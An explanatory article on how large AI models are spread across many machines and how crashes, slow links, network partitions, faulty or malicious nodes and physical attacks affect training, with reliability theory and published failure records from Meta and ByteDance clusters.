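# Attacks and failures in AI systems spread across networked machines

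## How one AI model is spread over many machines

Large AI models train and run on many computers that constantly exchange data over a network. They can therefore fail in ways that a program on one computer cannot. A cable can break, or one machine among thousands can die and leave the others idle. An attacker can flood the network with junk traffic, jam a radio channel or cut the power to a building. A machine can also keep working but send out wrong numbers, by accident or because its owner wants it to. The harm from any of these depends a great deal on how the designers divided the model among the machines. Eavesdropping, theft of weights and other attacks on confidentiality are outside the scope here.

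### Why one machine is not enough

A model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Training adjusts the weights in small steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of text, and every layer passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the next. The software then measures how wrong the output was (the loss) and works backwards through the layers to compute gradients, which indicate how to change each weight to reduce the loss. It adjusts the weights accordingly and starts the next step.

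A single graphics processor (GPU) has too little memory to hold a large AI model and would take too long to train one. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Life of a Token* that a model with 100 billion weights needs 200 gigabytes just to store them, and that training often takes four to ten times as much memory. The GPU they used for their measurements holds 48 gigabytes. They also estimate that a fairly small model of 1.3 billion weights would need more than three years on one such GPU to process a trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read. The time estimate is rough, as they acknowledge, but the largest models are far bigger, so one GPU would still be too slow.

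So engineers split the work over many nodes. A node here means one machine, or one group of chips that works and fails as a unit, and a link is the channel, wired or wireless, between two nodes. There are four main ways to split:

- In **data parallelism**, each node or group of nodes keeps a full copy of the model, a replica, and trains it on a different share of the data. The replicas then combine their gradients and all apply the same update.
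- **Pipeline parallelism** divides the layers into consecutive stages on different nodes, which pass activations along like an assembly line.
- **Tensor parallelism** cuts up the arithmetic inside each layer. Every GPU computes part of a matrix multiplication, and the layer cannot finish until the GPUs have put the parts together.
- **Expert parallelism** applies only to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many alternative sub-networks (the experts) and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The experts sit on different nodes, so tokens have to travel to them and back.

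Traffic differs enormously between the ways of splitting a model. The sizes and timings below are estimates that Avesani and colleagues worked out for a small model of 128 million weights on eight GPUs. The expert row has no comparable figure and is based on *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025).

| Form | What crosses the links | Amount | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients for the whole model | 256 MB | Once per weight update |
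| Pipeline | Activations forward, their gradients back | 50 MB each way | Once each way per mini-batch, between neighbouring stages |
| Tensor | Partial results inside each layer | 50 MB | Four times per layer: every 1.5 ms going forward, every 3 ms going back |
| Expert | Activations, to the experts and back | Varies with routing | Before and after every expert layer |

Tensor parallelism requires so much communication between GPUs that engineers usually keep it inside a single machine, where connections are fastest. Large training runs combine several forms of parallelism. For example, Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs using data, pipeline and tensor parallelism, and also split the input text along its length.

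The all-reduce operation combines the gradients. Every node contributes its values and receives the total. In the simplest method, each of *p* nodes sends its whole payload, of size *M*, to all the others, so each node sends (*p* − 1)*M*. A common alternative arranges the nodes in a ring and splits the payload into *p* pieces. The pieces travel round the ring, and each node adds its own values to them, until every node holds one finished piece. A second trip round the ring delivers the finished pieces to every node. Each node now sends only 2(*p* − 1)/*p* × *M*, which for eight nodes and 256 MB is 448 MB instead of 1,792 MB. However, this takes 2(*p* − 1) consecutive rounds, and every node must take part in each one. A tree-shaped version takes only about 2 log₂ *p* rounds, which suits small messages, but it also requires every node to take part.

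### One training step on twelve nodes

For example, a model might be split into three pipeline stages, A, B and C, with four replicas of each. The twelve nodes form four rows. In the first row, A1 feeds B1, which feeds C1, and the other rows follow the same pattern. The four replicas of each stage hold the same weights.

Each row gets its own share of the text. A1 runs its layers and sends activations to B1, B1 does the same for C1, and C1 computes the loss. Gradients then travel back from C1 to B1 to A1, and each node works out the corrections for its own weights. In practice, each row splits its text into smaller pieces so that all three stages can work at once. When the rows have finished, the As run an all-reduce among themselves, as do the Bs and the Cs. Every node applies its group's combined correction, which makes the four copies of each stage identical again, and the next step begins.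 In this scheme, called synchronous training, all nodes wait for each other at each exchange.

Now suppose B2 has a crash failure, meaning that it stops and sends nothing more. C2 has nothing to work on and A2 gets no gradients back, so row 2 can't finish its pass. The other three rows finish theirs but then get stuck, because all three all-reduces are missing a member, so one failed node leaves the other eleven idle. *FailBench* (Aljbab and Barrak, 2026) tested this kind of failure on eight GPUs by killing one worker. All six synchronous set-ups, which between them used data, pipeline and tensor parallelism, halted. The surviving workers hung for about 600 seconds before any error appeared, because that is the default time limit in PyTorch, the underlying software. With the limit set to 30 seconds in one of the set-ups, detection took 30 seconds.

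The weights are safe, since B1, B3 and B4 hold the same ones and a replacement can fetch them. Restarting row 2 can still be tricky. In *Go With The Flow* (2025), a design for training on unreliable nodes, a crash during the backward pass requires extra coordination between stages. A correlated failure, the loss of several nodes or links from one cause, can be worse. If all four Bs go down together, say because they shared a power supply, stage B can be restored only from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state.

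The harm from a slow link is less obvious. With the figures of Avesani and colleagues, each row of the grid needs about 720 milliseconds of computing and sends 50 MB at each crossing between stages. On links of 10 gigabits per second (a speed picked for illustration), a crossing takes 40 milliseconds. Each row makes four crossings, so the two passes take about 0.88 seconds. If the link between A2 and B2 drops to 1 gigabit per second, row 2 needs 1.6 seconds. The other rows have to wait for it, so one bad link out of twenty cuts the whole grid's speed by nearly half. Engineers call a node or transfer that holds up the rest a straggler.

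A partition is a break in the network that leaves groups of working nodes unable to reach each other. Its effect depends on where the break falls. If it separates the As from the Bs and Cs, neither side has a whole model, so neither can train. If it separates rows 1 and 2 from rows 3 and 4, each side has a complete model and could carry on alone, running each all-reduce across two replicas instead of four. The two models would then drift a little further apart with every step. Designers can decide in advance whether to allow this by setting a quorum, the minimum number of nodes that must report before the system proceeds. A quorum of three out of four replicas would stop both halves, while a quorum of two would let both continue and diverge.

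Finally, B2 might keep sending, but send wrong numbers. This is called a Byzantine failure, whether the cause is malice or malfunction. C2 then computes its loss and gradients from bad data, and A2 gets bad data back. The all-reduces mix row 2's corrections into everyone else's, and after a single step all twelve nodes hold altered weights. This can happen without an attacker. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a run at Meta in which one faulty machine made 32 weights, out of two trillion, jump by more than ten million. The faulty node can also be hard to find. *Sentinel* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for checking the traffic between stages, points out that an error may grow as it passes through later stages and become visible only there, which casts suspicion on an honest node.

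### What it means for the parts to cohere

Coherence means that the parts agree closely enough on weights and intermediate values to act as one model. In the grid, the copies of a stage must hold nearly the same weights, and the activations that reach C2 must be the ones that stage B's weights produce from that text. A crash stops the work but leaves the surviving copies in agreement. A partition in which both halves carry on makes the weights diverge. False values from B2 break the agreement along row 2 for a moment, but an all-reduce that works correctly then gives all four copies of each stage the same bad update. Their weights still match perfectly, so a check that only compared replicas would not detect the error.

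Synchronous training keeps the copies of a model identical. In asynchronous training the nodes do not wait for each other, so the copies drift apart and have to be brought back together. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) measured this drift while training a model of 8.6 billion weights on volunteers' machines. Their replicas averaged 5% of the weights every 20 steps, so each weight was averaged once in 400 steps. The copies drifted apart steadily between averagings, and the drift jumped around steps 10,000, 40,000 and 50,000, when many exchanges failed. The team found no measurable effect of these jumps on the loss, although the loss curve does wobble near step 40,000, when a large group of contributors left at once. They could measure drift only on their own machines, and they expect that the contributors' copies strayed further. There is therefore no known threshold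 for how far the copies can drift before training fails, but one can monitor whether the loss gets worse.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team at Google, 2026) describes a design that deliberately lets copies of a model drift apart so that a failure in one part of the hardware doesn't hold up the rest. The design divides the hardware into separate "learners", each with its own copy of the model. A central program merges updates from whichever learners have reported, provided there is a quorum, while training continues.

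### Stopping, slowing down, or carrying on with a worse model

A failure or attack can stop the system, slow it down, or leave it running with a worse or altered model. People in the field mostly measure stops and slowdowns, often as goodput, the share of allocated computing time spent on useful training steps. Goodput doesn't show whether the model has been altered, so a run that correctly computes every step on poisoned gradients can score close to 100%.

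Defences often trade one kind of damage for another. A short time limit gets a run moving again sooner after a crash, but it may also cause a slow node to be treated as dead. The method of Salpekar and colleagues would drop row 2 when B2 dies and let the other three rows continue while row 2 recovers. Training then slows modestly instead of stopping, but each step uses less data than planned until row 2 returns. They found no significant harm to the finished model, though their evidence comes from runs on 256 GPUs, far fewer than the 100,000 in the paper's title.

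Once training is over and the model is answering users, there are no gradients to combine. The replicas therefore run independently, and a crash in row 2 affects only the requests that row 2 was handling. A node that sends false values corrupts the answers that pass through it but does not change the weights. Machines within a row still exchange pipeline, tensor and expert traffic, so a single row is as fragile as it was during training.

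### From one cluster to a radio channel

A model is usually spread over one tightly coupled cluster with a single owner, identical machines and a fixed list of members. Links carry hundreds of gigabytes per second inside a machine and tens of gigabytes per second between machines, with delays measured in millionths of a second. Synchronous training makes sense under these conditions.

Past a certain size, a cluster has to span more than one building, which Salpekar and colleagues call inevitable above 100,000 GPUs. On Meta's network, a message between buildings takes 30 times as long as one within a rack, so they keep each replica inside one building and send only the gradient exchange between buildings. If the connection between buildings is cut, each side still has a complete model, which would not be true if the pipelines ran across buildings.

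Conditions are very different when the machines belong to volunteers on the internet. In the run that Avraham and colleagues report, the median contributor had a download speed of 703 megabits per second, and training continued through 607 departures and 669 arrivals in 40 days. An ordinary synchronous program would have aborted at the first departure. The system was still partly centralised. The organisers, a company called Pluralis, ran the first and last stages entirely on their own nodes, and only their nodes did the averaging, because an unreliable contributor in that role could have spoiled the round for everyone.

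Wireless devices such as phones, sensors and vehicles typically take part through federated learning, in which they keep their data and exchange only model updates. Each device holds a whole model, usually a small one, so there is no pipeline to break. But the devices share a radio channel with anyone in range, and they drop out when a battery dies or a car enters a tunnel.

### What an attacker controls

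It is most useful to sort attackers by what they control, because that settles which of these failures they can cause.

An attacker who controls only **outside traffic** can flood whatever has a public address. In a closed cluster, that may be the login and storage services but not the links between GPUs. A volunteer network is more exposed because its nodes must accept connections from strangers. The Agora run received 3.3 million requests to join from 612 clients and rejected 99.98% of the requests, mostly because it was full. The organisers interpret this as eager demand rather than an attack, but it gives an idea of the load that such a network's entry point has to handle.

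To control the **radio channel**, an attacker needs a transmitter within range but no access to any machine. A jammer mostly causes lost and late messages, since ordinary error checks discard damaged ones. **A neighbouring tenant** rents machines in the same data centre and shares its switches and cables with the victim. The tenant can create a straggler by sending heavy traffic over the shared links, without sending any messages to the victim's nodes. Training is rather sensitive to this because its traffic comes in short bursts, which can fill a link that looks half empty on average.

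All of these attackers can delay or silence nodes. An attacker who controls **a participating node** can also send false values, so this is the only position on the list from which changing the model is straightforward. Defences against this attacker rely on assumptions. For example, Dolatabadi and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the replicas at any stage are malicious and that honest workers run the first and last layers. In the twelve-node grid, the attacker can therefore control only one B node.

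**Physical force** means cutting cables or power, or destroying a building. The attacker needs no knowledge of the software. Such an attack almost inevitably causes correlated failures, so four replicas of stage B protect against it only if they are in different places.

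## What theory says about failures and attacks on networks

Before building a distributed system, engineers can use elementary probability to calculate how often some part will break and how much a spare copy will help. A few theorems, most of them older than large AI models, establish limits on what any design can do once messages stop getting through. Some of the assumptions behind these calculations and theorems no longer hold when an attacker causes the failures.

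### Why bigger clusters fail more often

Suppose that a chip suffers one interruption a year on average. Two such chips suffer two a year between them, so the average gap is six months, and for twelve chips it is one month. In general:

*time between failures of the cluster = time between failures of one chip ÷ number of chips*

The simulations in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* use this formula with one interruption per chip per year. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so 150,000 chips go about 3.5 minutes between interruptions, and 1.2 million chips go about 26 seconds. The failure rate is deliberately harsh and the chip counts are arbitrary, so these numbers aren't forecasts, but they are easy to rescale. If each chip ran for five years between interruptions, the 3.5 minutes would become 17.5.

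The gaps are only averages. If failures arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance of running for a time *t* without one is e^(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is the average gap. A cluster with an average gap of 3.5 minutes has about a 6% chance of running for ten minutes without a failure.

How much this matters depends on how many chips each failure stops. Suppose every failure halts the whole cluster for 30 seconds while the software drops the broken part and resumes. A cluster of 150,000 chips would run for 210 seconds between halts and lose an eighth of its time. A cluster of 1.2 million chips would run for 26 seconds between halts and lose more than half its time.

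If the 1.2 million chips are split into eight groups that can each carry on without the others, each group has 150,000 chips and is back to one failure every 3.5 minutes. The whole cluster has as many failures as before, but each one idles only an eighth of the chips. The Decoupled DiLoCo paper gives the rule of thumb that *M* separate groups have about the same goodput as a single group with *M* times fewer chips. In its simulations, both had a goodput of 88%. However, the groups have to keep training while one of them is missing, so their weights can't always match.

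### What a spare copy is worth

A model split into pipeline stages can run only when every stage is up. If it has ten stages, each on its own node that works 99% of the time, and the nodes fail independently, all ten are up 0.99¹⁰ of the time, or about 90%. The model is then down for a total of about 35 days a year.

In theory, adding a second node for each stage cuts downtime from 35 days a year to nine hours. Both nodes of a stage are down together only 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, so the stage is up 99.99% of the time and all ten stages are up about 99.9% of the time. But if a common cause, such as the failure of a shared power supply, takes down both replicas 1% of the time, availability falls to 0.99 × 0.999, or about 98.9%, and downtime rises to four days a year. A third replica of every stage would barely help, because the shared supply caps availability at 99% however many replicas depend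 on it.

The table gives these cases and three others, all worked out from the same 99%.

| Arrangement of the ten stages | Model can run | Downtime per year |
|---|---|---|
| One node per stage | 90.4% | 35 days |
| Two per stage, and all twenty nodes must take part | 81.8% | 66 days |
| Two complete pipelines, with no swapping between them | 99.1% | 3.3 days |
| Two per stage, and either can stand in for the other | 99.9% | 9 hours |
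| The same, plus one common cause that is down 1% of the time | 98.9% | 4 days |
| The same, but every stage has its own separate 1% common cause | 90.3% | 35 days |

The second row describes ordinary synchronous training, where adding spare copies lowers availability. When B2 crashed in the twelve-node grid, all eleven surviving nodes sat idle, even though three of them held the same weights as B2. A replica improves availability only if the software can keep running when another copy fails. The third and fourth rows use the same twenty nodes and differ only in whether a working node in one pipeline can replace a dead node in the other. Allowing this cuts downtime by about 90%.

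In the last row, both copies of every stage sit in the same rack, and each rack has a 1% chance of being down as a whole. The owner has paid for twenty nodes but gets almost the same availability as with ten. Software can also be a common cause of failure, since twenty machines in twenty buildings can crash together if they all install the same faulty update.

Attackers target whatever can make several replicas fail together. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 gives the chance of losing two hard drives that wear out independently, but an attacker who cuts the power to one replica has every reason to cut the power to the other at the same time. The chance of losing both is then roughly the chance that the attack succeeds, so extra replicas help only if the same attack can't reach them.

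### The CAP theorem

Spare copies raise another problem because they have to agree, and they can only do so by exchanging messages. In 2000 the computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured that no web service could guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance all at once. Gilbert and Lynch proved this in *Brewer’s Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, and the result is now known as the CAP theorem.

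Under their strict definitions, consistency means that the service behaves as if it had a single copy of the data and handled one request at a time. A read that starts after a write has finished must therefore return the new value or a later one. Availability means that every request to a working node eventually gets a response. Partition tolerance means that both guarantees must hold even if the network loses any number of messages.

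To prove this, suppose a bank keeps one copy of an account in London and another in Leeds, both showing £100, and the network between them loses every message.

1. A customer withdraws £100 in London. Availability requires London to respond, so it completes the withdrawal and records a balance of £0.
2. Afterwards, someone asks Leeds for the balance. Availability requires Leeds to respond as well.
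3. Leeds has received no message since the partition began. As far as it can tell, nobody has withdrawn anything, so it must do what it would do in that case and answer £100.
4. The question came after the withdrawal had finished, so consistency requires the answer £0.

The two requirements contradict each other, and better software can't fix this because the argument depends only on what information has reached Leeds. The bank can either refuse requests in Leeds until the network recovers, which gives up availability, or risk a wrong answer.

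Gilbert and Lynch also showed that slow messages can do the same damage as lost ones. If there is no upper limit on how long a message may take, a node can't tell whether a missing message is late or lost. A service that must always respond will therefore sometimes respond wrongly, even when every message would eventually have arrived. Clocks help if every message either arrives within a known time or never arrives. A node can then wait that long before treating a message as lost, so it gives out-of-date answers only when messages really have been lost. But a known maximum delay describes a network in normal use. If an attacker floods a link until messages take longer than the limit, the effect on the software is the same as a network partition, even though the link is still connected.

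In *A Critique of the CAP Theorem*, Kleppmann (2015) objects to the popular summary that a designer may pick any two of the three properties. Consistency and availability describe what an algorithm does, whereas a partition happens to it, so partition tolerance is an assumption about the network. He also finds a gap in the proof: its definition of availability sets no deadline, so a service that takes a week to respond still counts as available. If every partition ends eventually, Leeds can meet both requirements by waiting for the repair and then giving the right answer, so the contradiction arises only if a partition can last for ever.

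Kleppmann thinks real networks are better described by links that fail for a while and then recover, partly because he assumes they contain no malicious actor who can block messages indefinitely. That assumption is fair for a snapped cable but not for a jammer, so the theorem arguably fits attacks better than it fits the accidents for which people usually invoke it. In practice, few operators would accept an unlimited wait anyway, since idle chips cost money.

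Partitions also explain why designers often set a quorum of more than half the nodes. *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, a later paper by Gilbert and Lynch, places CAP among several results about a conflict between safety (nothing bad ever happens) and liveness (something good eventually happens). The best known concerns consensus, in which all nodes must settle on one value. If messages can take any length of time, no algorithm can guarantee consensus when even one node might crash. If the network is sometimes erratic but eventually settles down, consensus is possible as long as fewer than half of the nodes crash.

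The limit of a half comes from the same partition argument. A node that receives no messages from half of the nodes cannot distinguish a crash from a cut cable that has left them running on the other side. To tolerate a crash of half the nodes, the rest must proceed without them. But if a cable has been cut, both halves will proceed and may reach different decisions. Requiring a quorum of more than half prevents this, but an even split then stops both sides, as in the twelve-node grid. Nodes that send false messages are harder to tolerate than nodes that crash.

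### How CAP carries over to training

Decoupled DiLoCo redefines the three CAP properties for training. Consistency means that every chip works from the same synchronised weights. Availability means that training continues when hardware fails, and partition tolerance means that it continues when connections are slow or unstable.

By these definitions, ordinary synchronous training prioritizes consistency and gives up the other two. After a failure, elastic systems remove the broken chips and restart on the rest, which improves availability, but the whole cluster still has to stop while it reconfigures. An earlier method, DiLoCo, lets groups of chips train separately and merges their results only once every so many steps. This greatly reduces traffic, but every group must still take part in each merge, so one dead group can hold up the others. The team conclude that the remaining obstacle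 is the requirement for consistency, so their design merges the results of whichever groups have reported and lets the weights differ in the meantime.

The training version is an analogy with the theorem, and the original proof does not cover it. Availability in the training version means surviving crashes, but Gilbert and Lynch leave crashed nodes out of their analysis. Their definition of availability also requires every working node to respond, whereas training can count as continuing while some groups are absent. The training version treats partition tolerance as a second kind of availability rather than an assumption about the network. Nobody has proved that the three training properties are incompatible.

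A simple part of the theory does apply to AI training. If two halves of a cluster can't communicate, they can keep identical weights only by doing the same calculations on the same text, so the second half would contribute nothing.

The more important difference is that disagreement between copies does much more harm in a bank than in training. If a bank's London and Leeds branches have each paid out the same £100, averaging the two balances won't recover the money. Gilbert and Lynch give billing information and records of commercial transactions as examples of data that need strong consistency. In training, two copies of a model that have trained apart for a few steps are usually both slightly better than before, and a merged copy can keep some of what each has learned. Slightly stale weights do add error, but gradients are already noisy because each comes from a small sample of the text,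 and training works despite that noise.

Training tolerates only limited disagreement between copies of the weights, and Decoupled DiLoCo is designed to stay within that limit. It divides the weights into 24 fragments and merges each one every 24 steps. A group that has been away for a long time must fetch a recent copy from a healthy group within 24 merging steps, which keeps its weights no staler than any other group's. Gilbert and Lynch proposed a similar rule for web services, a weaker guarantee called Delayed-*t* consistency. It allows out-of-date answers while messages are being lost, but requires the copies to catch up within a fixed time *t* once the network works again. Both approaches limit how long copies can disagree, though in training the limit is a number of steps that the designers found to work.

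### Random failures and chosen targets

So far we have treated every node as equally important, but in many networks a few nodes have most of the connections. The damage then depends on whether nodes fail at random or an attacker chooses them. The classic treatment is *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* by Albert, Jeong and Barabási (*Nature*, 2000).

"Error and attack tolerance of complex networks" compared two artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In the first, a random network, every pair of nodes had the same chance of a link, so most nodes ended up with about four. The second grew one node at a time, and each new node was more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. This produces a few hubs and many nodes with only one or two links. Such a network is called scale-free because the number of nodes with *k* links falls off as a power of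 *k*, so there is no typical number of links. In a small example of 130 nodes, the five best-connected nodes and their direct neighbours made up 27% of the random network and more than 60% of the scale-free one.

Then they deleted nodes and measured the average number of steps between those that remained. When they deleted 5% of the scale-free network's nodes at random, this distance did not change, because nodes chosen at random nearly always have few links. When they deleted the 5% with the most links, the distance doubled. In the even network, it made little difference which nodes they deleted, because there were no hubs.

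Deleting enough nodes breaks a network into fragments. The even network fell apart once about 28% of its nodes were gone, however they were chosen. The scale-free network fell apart at 18% when the hubs were removed first. Under random removal, it had no clear breaking point and shrank as nodes dropped off one by one.

Albert and colleagues ran the same test on a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes. Removing 2.5% of the nodes at random had no effect on the distances between nodes, but removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled them. The network broke up when about 3% were removed this way, and a sample of 325,729 web pages broke up at 6.7%. According to *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a later review, the pattern extends to food webs, which should survive the random loss of most of their species but collapse when they lose about a fifth, starting with the best connected.

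Network scientists have since disputed how many real networks follow a power law, and whether the internet does so at the level of physical equipment. The nodes in the original map are autonomous systems, each of which is the entire network of a company or other organisation, rather than individual pieces of equipment. Breaking up the internet by removing 3% of nodes would therefore mean disabling all the equipment of about 186 of the best-connected organisations, many of which have sites in many cities. That would take a far larger attack than cutting a cable or flooding a server. The test also measures only whether a path exists, not how much traffic it can carry, so a network could pass and still be too congested to use. It also leaves out the response of real operators, who reroute traffic and make repairs.

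A training cluster is even further from the model, because engineers deliberately lay it out in a regular pattern, so there is little reason to expect the 18% or the 3% to apply to it. But the underlying point holds without a power law, as long as some nodes matter far more than others, and most AI systems have such nodes by design. The Agora run coped with hundreds of departing volunteers, but its averaging depended on Pluralis's own machines. The volunteers' departures resemble random failures, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if someone took down the company's nodes.

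### Star, ring and mesh

Three simple eight-node networks illustrate the same point and are small enough to check by hand. In a star, one node is the hub and the other seven connect only to it. In a ring, each node connects to two neighbours. In a full mesh, every node connects directly to every other.

| Layout | Links | Fewest nodes to remove to split the survivors | Fewest links to cut to isolate one node | Fewest links to cut to separate four nodes from the other four |
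|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 7 | 1 (the hub) | 1 | 4 (the four cut off are also separated from each other) |
| Ring | 8 | 2 (not neighbours) | 2 | 2 |
| Full mesh | 28 | No number is enough | 7 | 16 |

The star is the weakest against an attacker who knows the layout, because removing its hub leaves the other seven nodes unable to communicate. A ring stays connected after losing any one node, and the remaining nodes in a mesh can always reach each other directly.

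The ranking is different for random failures. If two of the eight nodes fail, with all 28 possible pairs equally likely, the star splits only when the hub is one of the two, which happens in 7 of the 28 cases (25%). The ring splits whenever the two are not neighbours, which happens in 20 cases (71%). A designer who worries about two random failures should therefore prefer the star, and one who worries about a single informed attacker should prefer the ring.

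The mesh is best in both cases but doesn't scale, because its number of links grows as *n*(*n* − 1)/2, which is almost 500,000 for 1,000 nodes. It can also be weaker than it looks. If a node's seven links leave the building through the same duct, one cut isolates the node, just as one power failure disabled the paired replicas. Redundancy therefore has to be measured by counting separate physical routes.

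A failure can halt a computation even when the network stays connected. If one link in a ring of eight nodes breaks, the nodes can all still reach each other the long way round. But ring all-reduce passes data around the full circle, so it stops at the break until the software arranges another route. On a mesh, the software can drop a dead node and form a new ring from the remaining seven. Recovery therefore depends on both the layout and the software's ability to use the connections that remain.

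Decoupled DiLoCo's network is roughly a star. The groups of chips exchange weights through a central program, the syncer, and contact each other directly only when one of them needs to recover. The team runs the syncer on ordinary processors, which they consider far more stable than the training chips, and divides it into as many parts as there are groups. This is a sensible way to protect a hub from random failure, but an attacker would target the syncer however rarely it fails on its own. Losing it would not stop the groups at once, since they don't wait for it, but their weights would drift apart while it was gone. The published experiments cover hardware failures and differences in speed, not how long a run could tolerate this drift.

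### Independent failures and the quality of the model

Most of the probabilities above assume that failures are independent. The formula for the time between failures is partly an exception. With 150,000 chips and one interruption per chip per year, there are about 411 interruptions a day on average, whether or not they are related. But a system that easily handles 411 separate interruptions spread over a day may not survive 411 at once when a power transformer fails.

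The Decoupled DiLoCo simulations also make this assumption, because they draw the number of failed chips at each step from a Poisson distribution, the standard description of events that occur independently at a steady rate. They remove a whole block of chips whenever one chip in it fails, which groups some failures together, but this does not represent the loss of a building or an attacker who waits for the worst moment.

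Theory helps even less with the quality of the finished model. The formulas treat every node as up or down, and CAP treats data as consistent or not, but a model trained on stale or missing updates can be slightly worse, much worse or no worse at all. Decoupled DiLoCo reports training a model of two billion weights on eight groups of chips that ran at different speeds. With a quorum of one, which let the syncer proceed as soon as a single group had reported, goodput was 100%, but the average score on vision tests was 25.7, against 37.6 when the syncer waited for all eight. When the syncer kept that quorum but used spare time to collect updates from a few more groups, goodput stayed at 100% and the score rose to 37.0. The availability formulas don't distinguish between these two runs with a quorum of one, so the difference in quality could be found only by training and testing both models.

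## Failure records from large training clusters

A few companies have published how many failures interrupted their large training runs and how much time they lost. These counts provide measured failure rates for the rule that a cluster with twice as many chips fails twice as often. The operators attribute the failures to faulty parts, bugs and maintenance, so no attacker chose which machines would break.

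### What interrupts a training run

While Meta was training Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs, the job stopped 466 times in 54 days, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Maintenance and deliberate changes accounted for 47 of these stops. The other 419 were unexpected, or about one every 3.1 hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems accounted for about 78% of the unexpected stops, and GPU problems for 58.7%. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

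A later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs had 678 unexpected interruptions. Salpekar and colleagues reported the original count and listed the causes. *PHOENIX* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites the count to argue for faster recovery.

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 155 | 22.9% |
| Devices on the server's internal PCIe connections | 122 | 18.0% |
| Operating-system faults and reboots | 77 | 11.4% |
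| Timeouts in the GPU communication library | 61 | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPU arithmetic | 50 | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% |
| Maintenance of a server | 42 | 6.2% |
| Numerical errors and silent data corruption | 37 | 5.5% |
| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% |
| Storage drives | 30 | 4.4% |
| Everything else | 20 | 2.9% |

Some of these failures had a common cause. For example, a single bug in the storage drives' built-in software left a growing number of drives unable to write data.

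ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has published a much broader record. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, counted about 55,000 incidents in 778,135 training jobs over three months. Errors from CUDA, Nvidia's GPU software, made up 36% of the incidents. Another 17% were deliberate restarts to change the code or data, and 10% were jobs that hung. The paper also describes two long runs on 9,600 GPUs under ByteRobust, the company's system for detecting and repairing failures. The table compares them with the Meta runs. The gaps and most of the rates were calculated from the published counts, assuming eight GPUs per server.

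| Run | GPUs | Unplanned interruptions | Average gap | Per 1,000 servers per day | Productive time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 3.1 hours | 3.8 | Over 90% |
| Later Meta job | About 32,000 | 678 in roughly ten weeks | 2.6 hours | 2.3 | 95–97% |
| ByteDance, ordinary model | 9,600 | 155 in three months | 14 hours | 1.4 | Up to 97% |
| ByteDance, mixture of experts | 9,600 | 94 in one month | 8 hours | 2.6 | Slightly lower |

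Wan and colleagues cite the Llama 3 log for a rate of one hardware failure every 2.78 hours. That number is 54 days divided by all 466 stops, including planned ones. Counting only unexpected hardware failures gives one about every four hours.

Failure rates differ a lot even within one company. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) analysed eleven months of jobs on two Meta clusters. One had 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days and the other had 2.3. On the first, the monthly average ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5, because a driver bug or a handful of servers with bad network links could cause most of the failures for weeks. Some apparent increases came from new health checks that caught previously unnoticed faults.

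Kokolis and colleagues used the higher rate to project a failure every 1.8 hours for a job on 16,384 GPUs and every 14 minutes for one on 131,072. They also report a measured average of one failure every 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, which is hard to reconcile with the projected rate of about one every 29 hours at that size. The Llama 3 log is closer to the projections. Meta saw a failure every three hours on 16,384 GPUs, while scaling up from the 7.9-hour average would predict one every half hour.

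Failures in large jobs also affect other users of a shared cluster. Kokolis and colleagues found that hardware failures affected only 0.2% of jobs but 18.7% of total running time, because large jobs are the most exposed to these failures. When a large job restarts, the scheduler may interrupt smaller ones to make room. One job on 1,024 GPUs failed and restarted 35 times, which interrupted other jobs 548 times.

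These failure records don't predict what an attacker would do. Switches and cables caused only 5.3% of the interruptions in the 32,000-GPU job, and network errors made up only 2.9% of the incidents at ByteDance, but those figures reflect how rarely links break by accident. The operators also have some interest in the results, since most of these papers present the operator's own model or recovery system alongside the failure counts.

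### Finding the faulty machine

Failure counts are a poor measure of lost time because some failures take much longer to diagnose than others. At ByteDance, a failure with a clear error message takes about a minute to detect and 2 to 15 minutes to trace. A hang leaves no message, and engineers took more than an hour and a half to diagnose one by hand. Silent data corruption, in which a chip gives wrong results without reporting an error, took more than eight hours of testing in one case. On Meta's 32,000-GPU job, all 37 interruptions from numerical errors came from seven servers, but the investigations lasted from several hours to several days.

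Automation helps much more with crashes than with wrong numbers. With ByteRobust, ByteDance took an average of 93 seconds to restart successfully after a CUDA error, but 71 minutes when the calculations produced invalid values. Nvidia's diagnostic tool catches only about 70% of the silent corruption in ByteDance's clusters. These are accidental Byzantine failures, and deliberate ones could be harder to detect.

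When other tests fail, ByteRobust searches for the faulty machine in two rounds. In an example with 24 machines, it splits them into six groups of four, and each group reruns a smaller version of the job. It then forms six new groups of four so that no two machines are together twice, and repeats the test. If one group fails in each round, the faulty machine is the only one in both groups. This works because usually only one machine is faulty. Two faulty machines could leave four candidates, and a malicious machine could run normally during the test. Only 1.23% of failures in 19 of ByteDance's largest jobs needed this search.

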